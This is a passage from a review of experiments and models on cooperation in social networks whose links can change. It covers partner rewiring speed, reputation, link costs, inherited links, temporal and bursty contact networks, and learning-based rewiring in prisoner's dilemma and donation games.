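| Defect | 7 | −1 |

Cutting a link to a defector now saved 5 points, more than the 4 that a new cooperator would bring. Mutual defection was also worse than having no link. Cuts rose to 22% of link changes, and people cut links as fast as they could when defection began to spread near the end. In seven of nine games, cooperation was above 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. Allowing one change per round was enough for a large improvement over a fixed network. Allowing 23, enough to review every other player, did no better than allowing five.

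The new payoffs could also have led people to defect as a precaution, because an exploited cooperator lost five times as much as before. The number of games was small, but the change in behaviour is what one would expect from the payoffs.

As in the model of Wu and colleagues, the absolute size of the payoffs matters once links can change. Here it determines whether a person earns more from a link than the 0 they would earn without it.

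### Can partners change too quickly?

Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, came to a different conclusion about rewiring speed. They recruited 1,529 people through Mechanical Turk for 90 networks with an average of 17 players. They used the same payoffs and procedure for changing links as Rand and colleagues. The game lasted 15 rounds, but the players did not know this in advance. They compared nine rewiring rates, from 0% to 100% of pairs per round, with ten networks at each rate.

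About 65% of players cooperated at the start in every condition. Cooperation held up best at a rate of 70% and declined at 0%, 30% and 100%. Shirado and colleagues consider the shape of this curve more important than the exact position of its peak.

In the early rounds, people had few partners and accepted almost anyone, including defectors. They became choosier once they had more partners. This early phase lasted a long time at low rates. At 10%, the number of links didn't stabilize until round 9, and cooperators kept gaining defecting partners. At 90% and 100%, the number of links stabilized in the first round.

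At the highest rates, cooperators cut many links to defectors, but defectors formed new links to cooperators even faster. Some cooperators then gave up and defected. Cooperators cut these links faster than defectors could form them only at rates between 70% and 90%. Some participants defected throughout, however many partners they lost, and Shirado and colleagues suggest that defection spread from them to people who would otherwise have cooperated.

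### How the designs lead to different answers

A rewiring rate can be compared with the number of changes that Wang and colleagues allowed by converting both into chances per player to change a link. In a group of 17, each player belongs to 16 pairs. At a rate of 70%, the computer draws about 11 of these pairs each round and lets the player decide in half of them.

| Experiment | Whose links a player can change | Chances per player per round | Result |
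|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues | people drawn at random, without their consent | about 1 or 3 | cooperation declined at 1 and lasted at 3 |
| Wang and colleagues | anyone, but new links need consent | 0.1 to 4.6 | faster was better, with most of the gain at low speeds |
| Shirado and colleagues | people drawn at random, without their consent | 0.4 to 8 | best at about 5.6 |

People who could choose anyone did well with about one chance to change partners every four rounds, while people who met random candidates did badly with one chance per round. Most random candidates were little use for escaping a defector, because only a fifth of pairs had links at the start of the game. At a rate of 10%, a player could expect to review an existing partner about once in five rounds, and that partner might well be a cooperator. Slow change may have failed in the experiment of Rand and colleagues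 because the computer rarely gave people the chance to leave a defector.

The rules about consent probably explain much of the disagreement over fast rewiring. Suppose cooperators refuse every link to a defector when they have the choice, and defectors accept every link to a cooperator. If chance determines which of the two decides, a cooperator and a defector will be linked half the time in the long run, whatever the rewiring rate. Faster rewiring only gets the network there sooner. If new links need both people's consent, a cooperator can cut a link to a defector once and never have to deal with that person again.

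This calculation shows why speed alone can't free cooperators who have no right to refuse, but it doesn't explain why 100% was worse than 70%. In the calculation, both sides always have the same number of chances to act, so the worse result at 100% must come from how people used those chances or from the small number of networks at each rate. Shirado and colleagues say that their results would probably have been different with mutual consent, which is how most real relationships begin.

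They also point out that Wang and colleagues' participants played repeatedly, while their own played only once. Practice is unlikely to have produced the differences between speeds, because Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the conditions and accounted for experience in their analysis. But it may have raised cooperation generally.

When links were updated at a rate of 30%, cooperation lasted in the experiment by Rand and colleagues but declined in the one by Shirado and colleagues, although both used the same payoffs and the same way of changing links. Rand and colleagues used slightly larger groups and gave each game a 20% chance of ending after every round, whereas the later games all ran for 15 rounds. Neither difference obviously explains why the results differed, so it seems unwise to treat any particular rate as the one people need to sustain cooperation.

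### The threat of being left

Partner choice could help cooperation by separating cooperators from defectors, or by making people afraid to defect. The models based on copying include only the separation, because their players, unlike people, never think ahead. In the experiment by Fehl and colleagues, people cooperated in 60% of their first-round choices when they could leave their partners, compared with 48% when they could not, even though nobody had left anyone yet. Cooperation also started at a higher level in the games run by Wang and colleagues when people could change partners.

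In a later experiment at Göttingen, groups of ten students played the same game with three partners each, but some had to pay €0.10 or €0.50 for every new link. Ending a link remained free. At the higher price, a player recovered the cost of a new link only after the new partner had cooperated for two rounds.

When links were free, the students ended about 23% of partnerships per round. At €0.50, they ended only 2.5%, so the network hardly changed. Cooperation was still higher than with fixed partners, and it did not differ significantly between the three prices. The researchers concluded that the possibility of leaving was enough to sustain cooperation.

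The students were also more likely to cooperate with a new partner when links cost €0.50 than when links were free. At any price, they almost never left a partnership in which both had cooperated. At €0.50, they did so once in 4,706 cases.

The price may have weakened the threat of being left by discouraging people from leaving, but also strengthened it, because anyone who lost a partner had to pay for a replacement. An experiment in which only the person who leaves has to pay could separate these effects. With ten groups per price, moderate differences in cooperation could also have gone unnoticed. The groups with and without a price may also have played at different times, since the students took part in 2009 and 2012 and the groups without a price appear to be those of the 2011 paper.

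People also cooperate more with partners they have more reason to keep. In *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* (2022), an experiment with 1,080 people, participants cooperated more with wealthier partners, at a cost to themselves, to keep them. They also sought out wealthier partners, which increased inequality in the network as a whole.

### When only some partners can leave

Most people can end some relationships easily but not others, such as those with relatives or colleagues. Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018), in *The strength of dynamic ties*, recreated this mixture with 334 students at two American universities. The students played in 20 groups, each on three kinds of network in random order. In one kind all links were fixed, in another people could replace any one partner after every three rounds, and in the third only half the links were replaceable. People chose separately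 whether to cooperate with each partner.

In half the groups, people choosing a new partner could see how often each candidate had cooperated. The table shows the share of cooperative choices in the last three of 12 rounds.

| Links | Without reputations | With reputations |
|---|---|---|
| All replaceable | 92% | 98% |
| Half replaceable | 86% | 90% |
| All fixed | 70% | 73% |

One replacement every three rounds was again enough to raise cooperation substantially, which supports Wang and colleagues' finding. When only half the links were replaceable, cooperation also rose on both kinds of link. Over the whole game in these mixed networks, people cooperated in 88.5% of choices on replaceable links and 81.1% on fixed ones. The rate on fixed links was significantly higher than in networks where every link was fixed.

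Fear of being left can't fully explain this, because a partner on a fixed link can't leave. The effect was also just as large in groups where nobody could see reputations, which suggests that people weren't cooperating with their fixed partners to impress potential new ones.

Harrell and colleagues suggest that cooperation spills over from one relationship to another. After each opportunity to replace a partner, people cooperated more both on links they could change and on links they could not. People who had just lost a partner also cooperated more with everyone, but only for one round. They seem to have taken the loss as a reason to change their behaviour in general, not just towards those who might leave next. Crosstalk between relationships, which weakens reciprocity in the model discussed earlier, can therefore also help cooperation.

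The same people cooperated more in their second network than in their first, and still more in their third. This somewhat supports the suspicion that practice raised cooperation in the games run by Wang and colleagues.

### Reputation or the freedom to leave?

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, participants could leave partners and see the recent behaviour of everyone in the group, including possible new partners. Either ability could have raised cooperation. *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups* (2015) concludes that reputation is responsible. Participants in this experiment could change their network, and the researchers varied how much of each other's past behaviour they could see. With longer records, cooperators found each other more reliably and their links lasted longer.

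*Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (2018) reports the largest experiment on the question and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In the experiment, 2,675 people played on fixed or changing networks, with different amounts of information about reputation. They used reputations to choose partners, but the level of cooperation depended on whether they could change partners, not on whether they could see reputations.

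The two results may be less opposed than they appear, because reputation seems to help cooperation but isn't necessary for it. People without access to reputations can still learn from experience which partners defect and leave them, although they have to choose new partners blindly. Cooperation among the Göttingen students increased when they could leave partners, even though they had no public record of each other's behaviour. In the experiment of Harrell and colleagues, the freedom to replace partners raised cooperation by 22 percentage points without reputations, and adding reputations raised it by another 6.

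The 2018 experiment with 2,675 people also found that when participants could treat each partner differently, they cooperated as much on fixed networks as on changing ones. A person who can defect against one partner alone has less need to leave, because retaliation no longer harms the others. But the students in Göttingen and in the experiment by Harrell and colleagues could also treat partners separately, and the freedom to leave still helped them considerably. Being able to treat partners separately probably reduces the benefit of being free to leave, but doesn't always remove it.

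Information about how others have played may do little to increase cooperation when people cannot choose their partners. In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016) had 156 people play repeated two-person games in groups of six. Some knew only the results of their own games, while others saw the results of every game in the group. The extra information did not increase cooperation.

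In *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini, 2016), participants could pay to appear more cooperative than they were. Overall cooperation hardly changed, but participants who bought a better reputation ended up better off than honest ones. If cooperation depended mainly on reputation, false reputations would probably have reduced it more.

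Charging for information can reduce cooperation, however. In *Know Thy Neighbor* (2014), people could cut links freely and form new ones by mutual consent, but cooperation fell when they had to pay to learn how a stranger had behaved. The Göttingen students paid for links instead and cooperated as much as before, perhaps because they could still learn what they needed about their existing partners for free.

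### Moving away

Moving away from a defector is a much weaker form of partner choice. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, placed people on a grid with empty spaces, where they played their neighbours and could move short distances. Being able to move had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because cooperators at the edge stopped tolerating defectors and defected too.

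A cooperator on a network can drop one defector and keep everyone else. On a grid, a cooperator at the edge of a cluster may have to leave cooperating neighbours behind to get away from a defector, and the defector can follow. In simulations, too, rewiring generally worked better than moving.

### People don't need to copy richer partners

In the models of Zimmermann et al., Santos et al. and Fu et al., well-connected cooperators earn more and others copy them. This can't explain the cooperation in most of the experiments, because participants couldn't see others' total earnings. Rand et al., Wang et al. and Shirado et al. told participants what others had done but not what they had earned. Fehl et al. showed participants what a partner earned from their shared game, but not the partner's total.

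People respond mainly to how their partners treat them. Shirado and colleagues estimated how likely people are to change their action, given the share of their partners who cooperated in the previous round. Their equations give the following results for an average participant.

| Share of partners who cooperated | A cooperator starts to defect | A defector starts to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 10% |
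| Half | 40% | 29% |
| All | 5% | 59% |

Cooperators and defectors both tend to follow their partners, as they would if they were copying them. But the table also shows that cooperators are more likely to defect when their partners defect than defectors are to cooperate when their partners cooperate, so cooperation should decline unless people can change partners. Some people also switch to a strategy that none of their partners is using, which could not happen if people only copied their partners.

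This imbalance may depend on whether people can see their neighbours' payoffs. Jordan and colleagues describe three earlier experiments on fixed networks in which defection spread between partners but cooperation did not. Participants in those experiments did see their neighbours' total payoffs. Defectors usually earned more, and seeing this may have discouraged people who would otherwise have followed a cooperative partner. In the models, copying successful neighbours supports cooperation once cooperators have enough partners, but among people on a fixed network it could undermine cooperation.

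When players had no information about payoffs, both cooperation and defection spread on the fixed networks of Rand and colleagues. Jordan and colleagues conclude that defection still spreads on fast-changing networks but cooperation does not, because people switch to cooperation whatever their partners do, hoping to attract better ones. Their average over all rounds doesn't quite fit this, since defectors with more cooperating partners were more likely to start cooperating on fast-changing networks too. They had predicted that people would take less notice of their partners early on, when many new links were forming, so the conclusion may apply mainly to the early rounds.

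Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, examined the decisions of 400 people who played on a square lattice. The lattice stayed fixed in 15 groups, while in the other ten groups the population structure changed after every interaction. People changed their behaviour in much the same way in both conditions, but not in the way that lets cooperators win in the best-known lattice models. Fixed networks may therefore fail to help cooperation in experiments because people don't learn as those models assume.

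Many models also assume that a player treats all partners alike. In one experiment, 100 Göttingen students each played 30 rounds with three fixed partners and could choose separately for each one. Only 3% cooperated equally often with all three. On average, the students cooperated in 71% of rounds with the partner they treated best and 37% with the one they treated worst. Models with direct reciprocity describe such people better than models in which everyone is either a cooperator or a defector.

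Some results of the copying models don't depend on copying, though. The formulas for active linking show when cooperators earn more than defectors because they have more and better partners, and that incentive exists however people learn about it. In the experiments of Shirado and colleagues, cooperators ended up with more partners than defectors at every rewiring rate. The experiments call into question whether people respond to the incentive as the copying models assume, and therefore any critical speed calculated from a particular copying rule.

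### Partner choice outside the laboratory

Sorting and mutual influence are hard to tell apart in everyday life because both make partners alike. Smith, Larroucau and colleagues (2018), in *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation*, tried to separate them among the Hadza of Tanzania, who often move between camps. In four different years, they had people in a total of 56 camps play a public goods game. Contributions were similar within camps and differed widely between them, as expected if people choose their partners.

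But people who contributed a lot in one year did not reliably do so in another, and people with similar contributions were not noticeably more likely to live together later. The best predictor of a person's contribution was the average contribution of their current campmates. The Hadza therefore seem to have adjusted to their campmates more than they chose similar ones. This doesn't rule out partner choice, since people may join a camp for its food or their relatives and choose their closest partners within it. But it does suggest that cooperators can end up together without consistently cooperative people seeking each other out.

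## Networks that change without choice, and linking habits that undo cooperation (2018–2026)

The Hadza seem to end up among people who behave like them without seeking them out. Since 2018, several models have removed partner choice. Players inherit links from their parents or get them by chance, or the whole network changes for reasons unrelated to anyone's behaviour. Some of these networks help cooperators even though nobody leaves a defector. In others, the way players form links evolves until cooperation collapses.

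### Inherited partners

The biologist Erol Akçay (2018), in *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*, modelled a group in which players are born and die. A newcomer links to each of its parent's partners with one probability and to everyone else in the group with another. Nobody can tell who cooperates, and nobody drops a partner, so links change only when players are born or die. Newcomers inherit both probabilities and a strategy from their parent, and occasional mutations let all three evolve.

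Cooperation and linking then affect each other in a loop:

1. While most links are inherited, the offspring of cooperators grow up among cooperators and the offspring of defectors among defectors. Help goes mostly to other cooperators, so cooperation spreads.
2. Once cooperators are common, almost any stranger is a cooperator. Players who make more random links receive more help and have more offspring, so random linking spreads.
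3. Random links connect players who are no more alike than chance would make them. A new defector now has plenty of cooperating partners.
4. Defectors earn more than cooperators, and cooperation collapses.

A small rise in random linking can change the network a great deal. For example, in a group of 100, newcomers might always link to their parent, link to each of the parent's partners with probability 0.8, and link to anyone else with probability 0.01. If everyone is equally likely to reproduce and to die, players have about nine partners on average, and each newcomer makes about one random link. Raising the probability of random links to 0.05 gives each newcomer about four of them, but the average number of partners rises to 23 because later newcomers inherit the extra links.

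In the rewiring models, a cooperator who links to a defector can leave, but Akçay's players can't. Even when cooperators quickly leave defectors, as in active linking, forming links too eagerly can undo cooperation. Pacheco and colleagues set this eagerness themselves, but Akçay's loop suggests that selection could raise it, since each player benefits from more links as long as most others cooperate.

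Akçay found that the loop stops if links are costly enough. Players then gain little or nothing from an extra random link, so most links remain inherited and cooperation survives. However, link costs can use up some or all of the group's gains from cooperation, because a cost that deters new links must take up much of a link's value, and players also bear it on the links they keep. Hanaki and colleagues found the same drawback. In Akçay's model, the group did better when an outside factor kept the inheritance of links high, so that it did not depend on costs alone.

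### Two networks that take turns

*Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (Su, McAvoy and Plotkin, 2023) studies networks that change at random times, regardless of what the players do. The simplest example has 40 players in two halves. One half is a star, in which a hub is linked to 19 players who have no other partners. In the other half, all 20 players are linked to each other. A single link joins the halves. From time to time, the two halves swap structures.

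The model uses the donation game with death-birth updating and weak selection, the same conditions as for the rule b/c > z. If either network stays fixed, selection opposes cooperation however large the benefit is, and it favours spite, paying a cost to harm a partner. But if each player updates its strategy once on average between swaps, selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds about 7.

The swap works because cooperation spreads in the star faster than it declines in the dense half. Players at the edge of the star can copy only the hub, so they soon cooperate if the hub does. In the dense half, each defector can exploit many cooperators, and cooperation declines. Players average 10.5 partners in both networks, so the swap does not work by giving them fewer partners.

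On a fixed network, cooperators fill the star but nearly disappear from the dense half. Cooperation can't spread across because the cooperator at the junction faces many defectors at once. Eventually a defector takes over the hub, the rest of the star copies it, and cooperation dies out.

After a swap, the half that cooperators have filled becomes dense, and their numbers there fall slowly. The half where they were rare becomes a star, where they can spread quickly. If the next swap comes soon enough, they gain in both halves.

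Su and colleagues trace this process starting with cooperators in both hubs. A defecting hub would convert its star just as quickly, so this example shows how cooperators can win but not how often they do. The threshold of 7 comes from a calculation in which the first cooperator is equally likely to appear anywhere in the network.

The timing of the swaps matters a great deal. For a large population with equal halves, the formula gives these thresholds:

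| Average updates per player between swaps | b/c required |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 16 |
| 100 | 106 |

If swaps are rarer still, the population behaves as it would on a fixed network. Cooperation becomes impossible once the number of updates per player between swaps exceeds about 2.4 times the population size. Cooperation is also easier when the two groups are similar in size. With one update per player between swaps, the threshold for cooperation is 8.6 if one group contains 70% of the players and 22 if it contains 90%.

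The effect can be even larger in networks with more groups. With 1,200 players in four stars and four dense groups, all connected through their hubs, swapping reduced the threshold from 188.1 to 3.49. Swapping also helped when the groups were sparse and dense random networks instead of stars and complete groups. The benefit was smaller when the two networks differed in only a few links. Under birth-death updating, swapping makes it harder for selection to favour spite but doesn't make cooperation worthwhile, so the result depends on the update rule, as b/c > z does.

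### Contacts at a conference, a school and an office

Real networks don't alternate between stars and dense groups. In *Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) used records of people's contacts at a scientific conference, in a French office, and in a French high school in two years. They divided each record into windows of one to 24 hours and made a network, or snapshot, from the contacts in each window.

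Simulated players, half of them cooperators at the start, then played the weak prisoner's dilemma on the snapshots in order, with a set number of rounds on each. After every round, players could copy a partner who had earned more. For comparison, the researchers ran the same game on a fixed network that included every contact in the record.

Changing networks had more cooperation than the fixed one at almost every level of temptation to defect, over a wide range of rounds per snapshot. They did worse only when players had few rounds before the next change, which left cooperators no time to form clusters. Li and colleagues say this is why Cardillo and colleagues, whose simulations had only one round per snapshot, found in 2014 that changing contacts favour defectors.

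Part of the benefit may come from having fewer partners at a time, since each snapshot includes only some of the contacts in the fixed network. In simulations on artificial networks, the advantage of changing links shrank when a larger share of the links was active in each snapshot. The number of rounds is also hard to match to real life. The simulations used up to 5,000 rounds per snapshot, which would be more than one per second if a snapshot covered an hour.

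Li and colleagues also measured how much a network changes from one snapshot to the next, as the share of distinct links across the two snapshots that appear in only one of them. If each snapshot has ten links and six are in both, eight of the 14 distinct links appear in only one snapshot, so the share is about 0.57. Cooperation did best when this share was neither very high nor very low.

### Whether bursts of contact help

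Human contacts tend to come in bursts separated by long gaps. When Li and colleagues shuffled the times of the contacts and the people involved, the bursts disappeared and cooperation generally increased. They conclude that bursts make it harder for cooperators to form stable clusters, because people are active at different times.

Su and colleagues found that the effect depends on whether the links or the switches between networks come in bursts. They divided the links of a 100-player network between two networks and switched back and forth between them. When one had far more links than the other, the b/c required for cooperation was about twice as high as when both had the same number. With equal numbers of links, alternating periods of fast and slow switching typically lowered the required b/c by about 20%.

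In *Bursty Switching Dynamics Promotes the Collapse of Network Topologies* by Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2025), each link switches on and off independently. Inactive periods vary moderately in length, while active periods are mostly short but occasionally very long. Players earn payoffs and copy others only through active links. The researchers tested networks of 100 players, each with the same number of potential partners, under death-birth updating. With all links always active, cooperation would require b/c above 4.3 with four partners, 6.7 with six and 9.3 with eight. Switching lowered these thresholds, most clearly when players had many potential partners and links were inactive for longer.

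This doesn't show that bursts help, because the comparison is with links that never switch off, not with links that switch more regularly. Having fewer active partners probably explains some of the improvement, although Zeng and colleagues say the average number of active partners alone does not predict the threshold.

In *Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions*, Meng, McAvoy and Li (2025) found no such improvement when everyone has the same number of potential partners. They proved that the threshold then approaches that number whatever the timing of the contacts, and bursts made no difference in their calculations. Their players earn payoffs only from current contacts, but can copy anyone they meet at any point in the sequence. Their model also averages payoffs over current contacts instead of adding them up. These differences may explain why their results conflict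 with those of Zeng and colleagues. If so, switching links on and off helps mainly when it also limits whom players can copy.

The results on bursts are easier to compare side by side:

| Source | What comes in bursts | Comparison | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | recorded human contacts | the same contacts, shuffled | harder |
| Su and colleagues | the number of links | equal numbers of links | harder |
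| Su and colleagues | changes of network | changes at a steady rate | easier |
| Zeng and colleagues | the activity of each link | links that are always active | easier |
| Meng and colleagues | the activity of each link, with equal numbers of potential partners | the threshold for any timing | no change |

### When hubs have their contacts

Timing matters more when some people have many more potential partners than others. Meng and colleagues calculated, for any sequence of contacts, the b/c that cooperation requires when it starts from one cooperator. The required b/c was lower when people with few potential partners had their contacts early and those with many had theirs later. Early contacts matter most because much of a strategy's spread happens soon after it appears.

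They tested this on contact records from an office, a high school, an exhibition and a hospital. When the snapshots that involved hubs least came first, the threshold fell in the office, the school and the exhibition. In the hospital, cooperation was impossible at any b/c in the original order but possible in the new one. They also tested thousands of artificial networks with hubs. With fixed links, cooperation was impossible at any b/c on some of these networks, and on sparse ones it required a b/c above the average number of partners. With well-ordered contacts, cooperation was possible on all of them, at a b/c close to that average.

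Meng and colleagues suggest that offices and hospitals could schedule meetings this way. But the sequence in the model begins when the first cooperator appears, and a real organisation would rarely know when that happens. The results also assume weak selection, so a better order changes the odds of cooperation only slightly in any one attempt.

In a network that grows by adding players who prefer well-connected partners, the oldest players become hubs and have many of the early contacts. Meng and colleagues found this order of contacts the least favourable for cooperation, and the reverse order the most favourable. Sheng, Li and Wang (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics on sequential temporal networks*, found that growing networks can favour cooperation when the corresponding fixed networks do not. These findings are compatible because Meng and colleagues compared different orders of the same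 contacts, whereas Sheng and colleagues compared growing networks with fixed ones.

Unequal numbers of partners make it harder for a lone cooperator to take over a fixed network under weak selection, but can make it easier when links come and go. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*, compared networks with and without hubs, all with 200 players and an average of six potential partners. Cooperation needed a lower b/c on the networks with hubs when 30% of links were active at a time, but a higher one when 70% were active, as it does when links are fixed.

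They attribute the advantage to speed, because a network with hubs lets one strategy take over a snapshot sooner, before the links change again. The advantage shrank when each snapshot lasted longer. Contact records had the same pattern. With windows of 30 minutes at a conference and in a hospital, or two hours in a school and an office, a lone cooperator was more likely to take over on the real networks than on versions where everyone had nearly the same number of partners. With windows of six or 12 hours, which include more links, the result reversed.

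### Learning whom to leave

Other recent models keep partner choice but let players learn when to use it. In *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* by Weng and Lee (2025), simulated players have an average of four partners each and learn through Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a player estimates the long-term value of each option and adjusts the estimate after every reward. Each player learns separately for each partner whether to cooperate. At regular intervals, a player who cooperated with a partner who defected can also choose whether to replace that partner, and it learns how to make this choice from the rewards since the last opportunity.

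The payoffs are those of a donation game with b − c = 1 and c between 0 and 0.3, so b/c is at least 4.3. This makes cooperation much easier than the b/c = 2 that Santos and colleagues used. When players could change partners after every round, cooperation exceeded 90% in most games with b/c above about 6.6. Cooperation was much lower when they could change partners only every 100 rounds, but partly recovered when they could change only every 10,000 rounds and c was low.

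Weng and Lee then compared ways of leaving and replacing partners at b/c ≈ 6.6. In the simplest version, players dropped partners with a fixed probability of 10% and chose new ones at random. They also tested Bush–Mosteller learning, in which a satisfying result makes a player more likely to repeat its last choice and the player does not estimate long-term value.

| How players decide to leave | How they choose a new partner | Result |
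|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | at random | the baseline for the other versions |
| 10% chance | a cooperator | almost full cooperation with a chance to leave every round, then a decline towards the baseline as chances became rarer |
| Q-learning | at random | high cooperation, except with a chance every 100 rounds |
| Q-learning | a cooperator, or a player with similar behaviour | above 80% at every interval |
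| Bush–Mosteller | a cooperator, or a player with similar behaviour | above the baseline, but lower and more variable than with Q-learning |

If players can change partners every round and recognise cooperators, dropping partners at random already leads to almost full cooperation, so learning when to leave adds little. Learning matters more when players can rarely change partners. However, the 80% figure is hard to reconcile with the wider set of simulations, in which cooperation fell sharply at an interval of 100 rounds once b/c was below about 7.7.

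The comparison between the two learning methods isn't entirely fair either. Bush–Mosteller learners decided at random whether to leave 20% of the time, compared with 2% for Q-learners, which may explain some of their worse performance. All players could also learn to treat each partner differently, which let them retaliate against defectors without leaving them, so partner choice is probably not responsible for all the cooperation.

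### Links as the players

In *Edge Games*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) model partner choice as a game in which the links are the players. A link that cooperates represents an active partnership, and one that defects represents an unused partnership. This simplifies the problem because each link has only two options, whereas a person with 11 potential partners has 2,048 possible sets of partners to choose from.

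All the links that meet at one person form a group, so every link belongs to two groups, one at each end. A cooperating link contributes to both groups. Each group multiplies its contributions by a fixed number and divides the result equally among all its links, including those that contributed nothing. A link switches if the other option would give it a higher payoff, so links do not copy one another.

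If every person has four links and the multiplier is 5, a contribution of 1 becomes 5, and the contributing link gets back 1.25 from each group. Contributing is then profitable whatever the other links do. In general, all links cooperate if the multiplier exceeds the largest number of links that any person has. But then there is no social dilemma, because contributing benefits the contributor, so the model doesn't explain how cooperation survives when defection is more profitable.

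Limiting the number of active partnerships per person makes the game more useful. If more links cooperate at one end than the limit allows, that group receives nothing and its cooperating links lose their contributions. When everyone has four links, the multiplier must be between 4 and 8. Below 4, a link gets back less than 1 from each contribution of 1. Above 8, a link may keep cooperating even when one end is far over the limit, because its profit at the other end exceeds the 1 it would save by stopping. With a multiplier of 9, for instance, that profit is 9/4 − 1 = 1.25.

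Where people have different numbers of links, each group needs its own multiplier, between one and two times its number of links. Wu and colleagues propose the method for assigning partners in systems such as fleets of delivery drones, and report that it gives better results in less computing time than other optimisation algorithms. The designer of such a system can set rewards that favour cooperation, whereas players in the prisoner's dilemma must accept rewards that favour defection.
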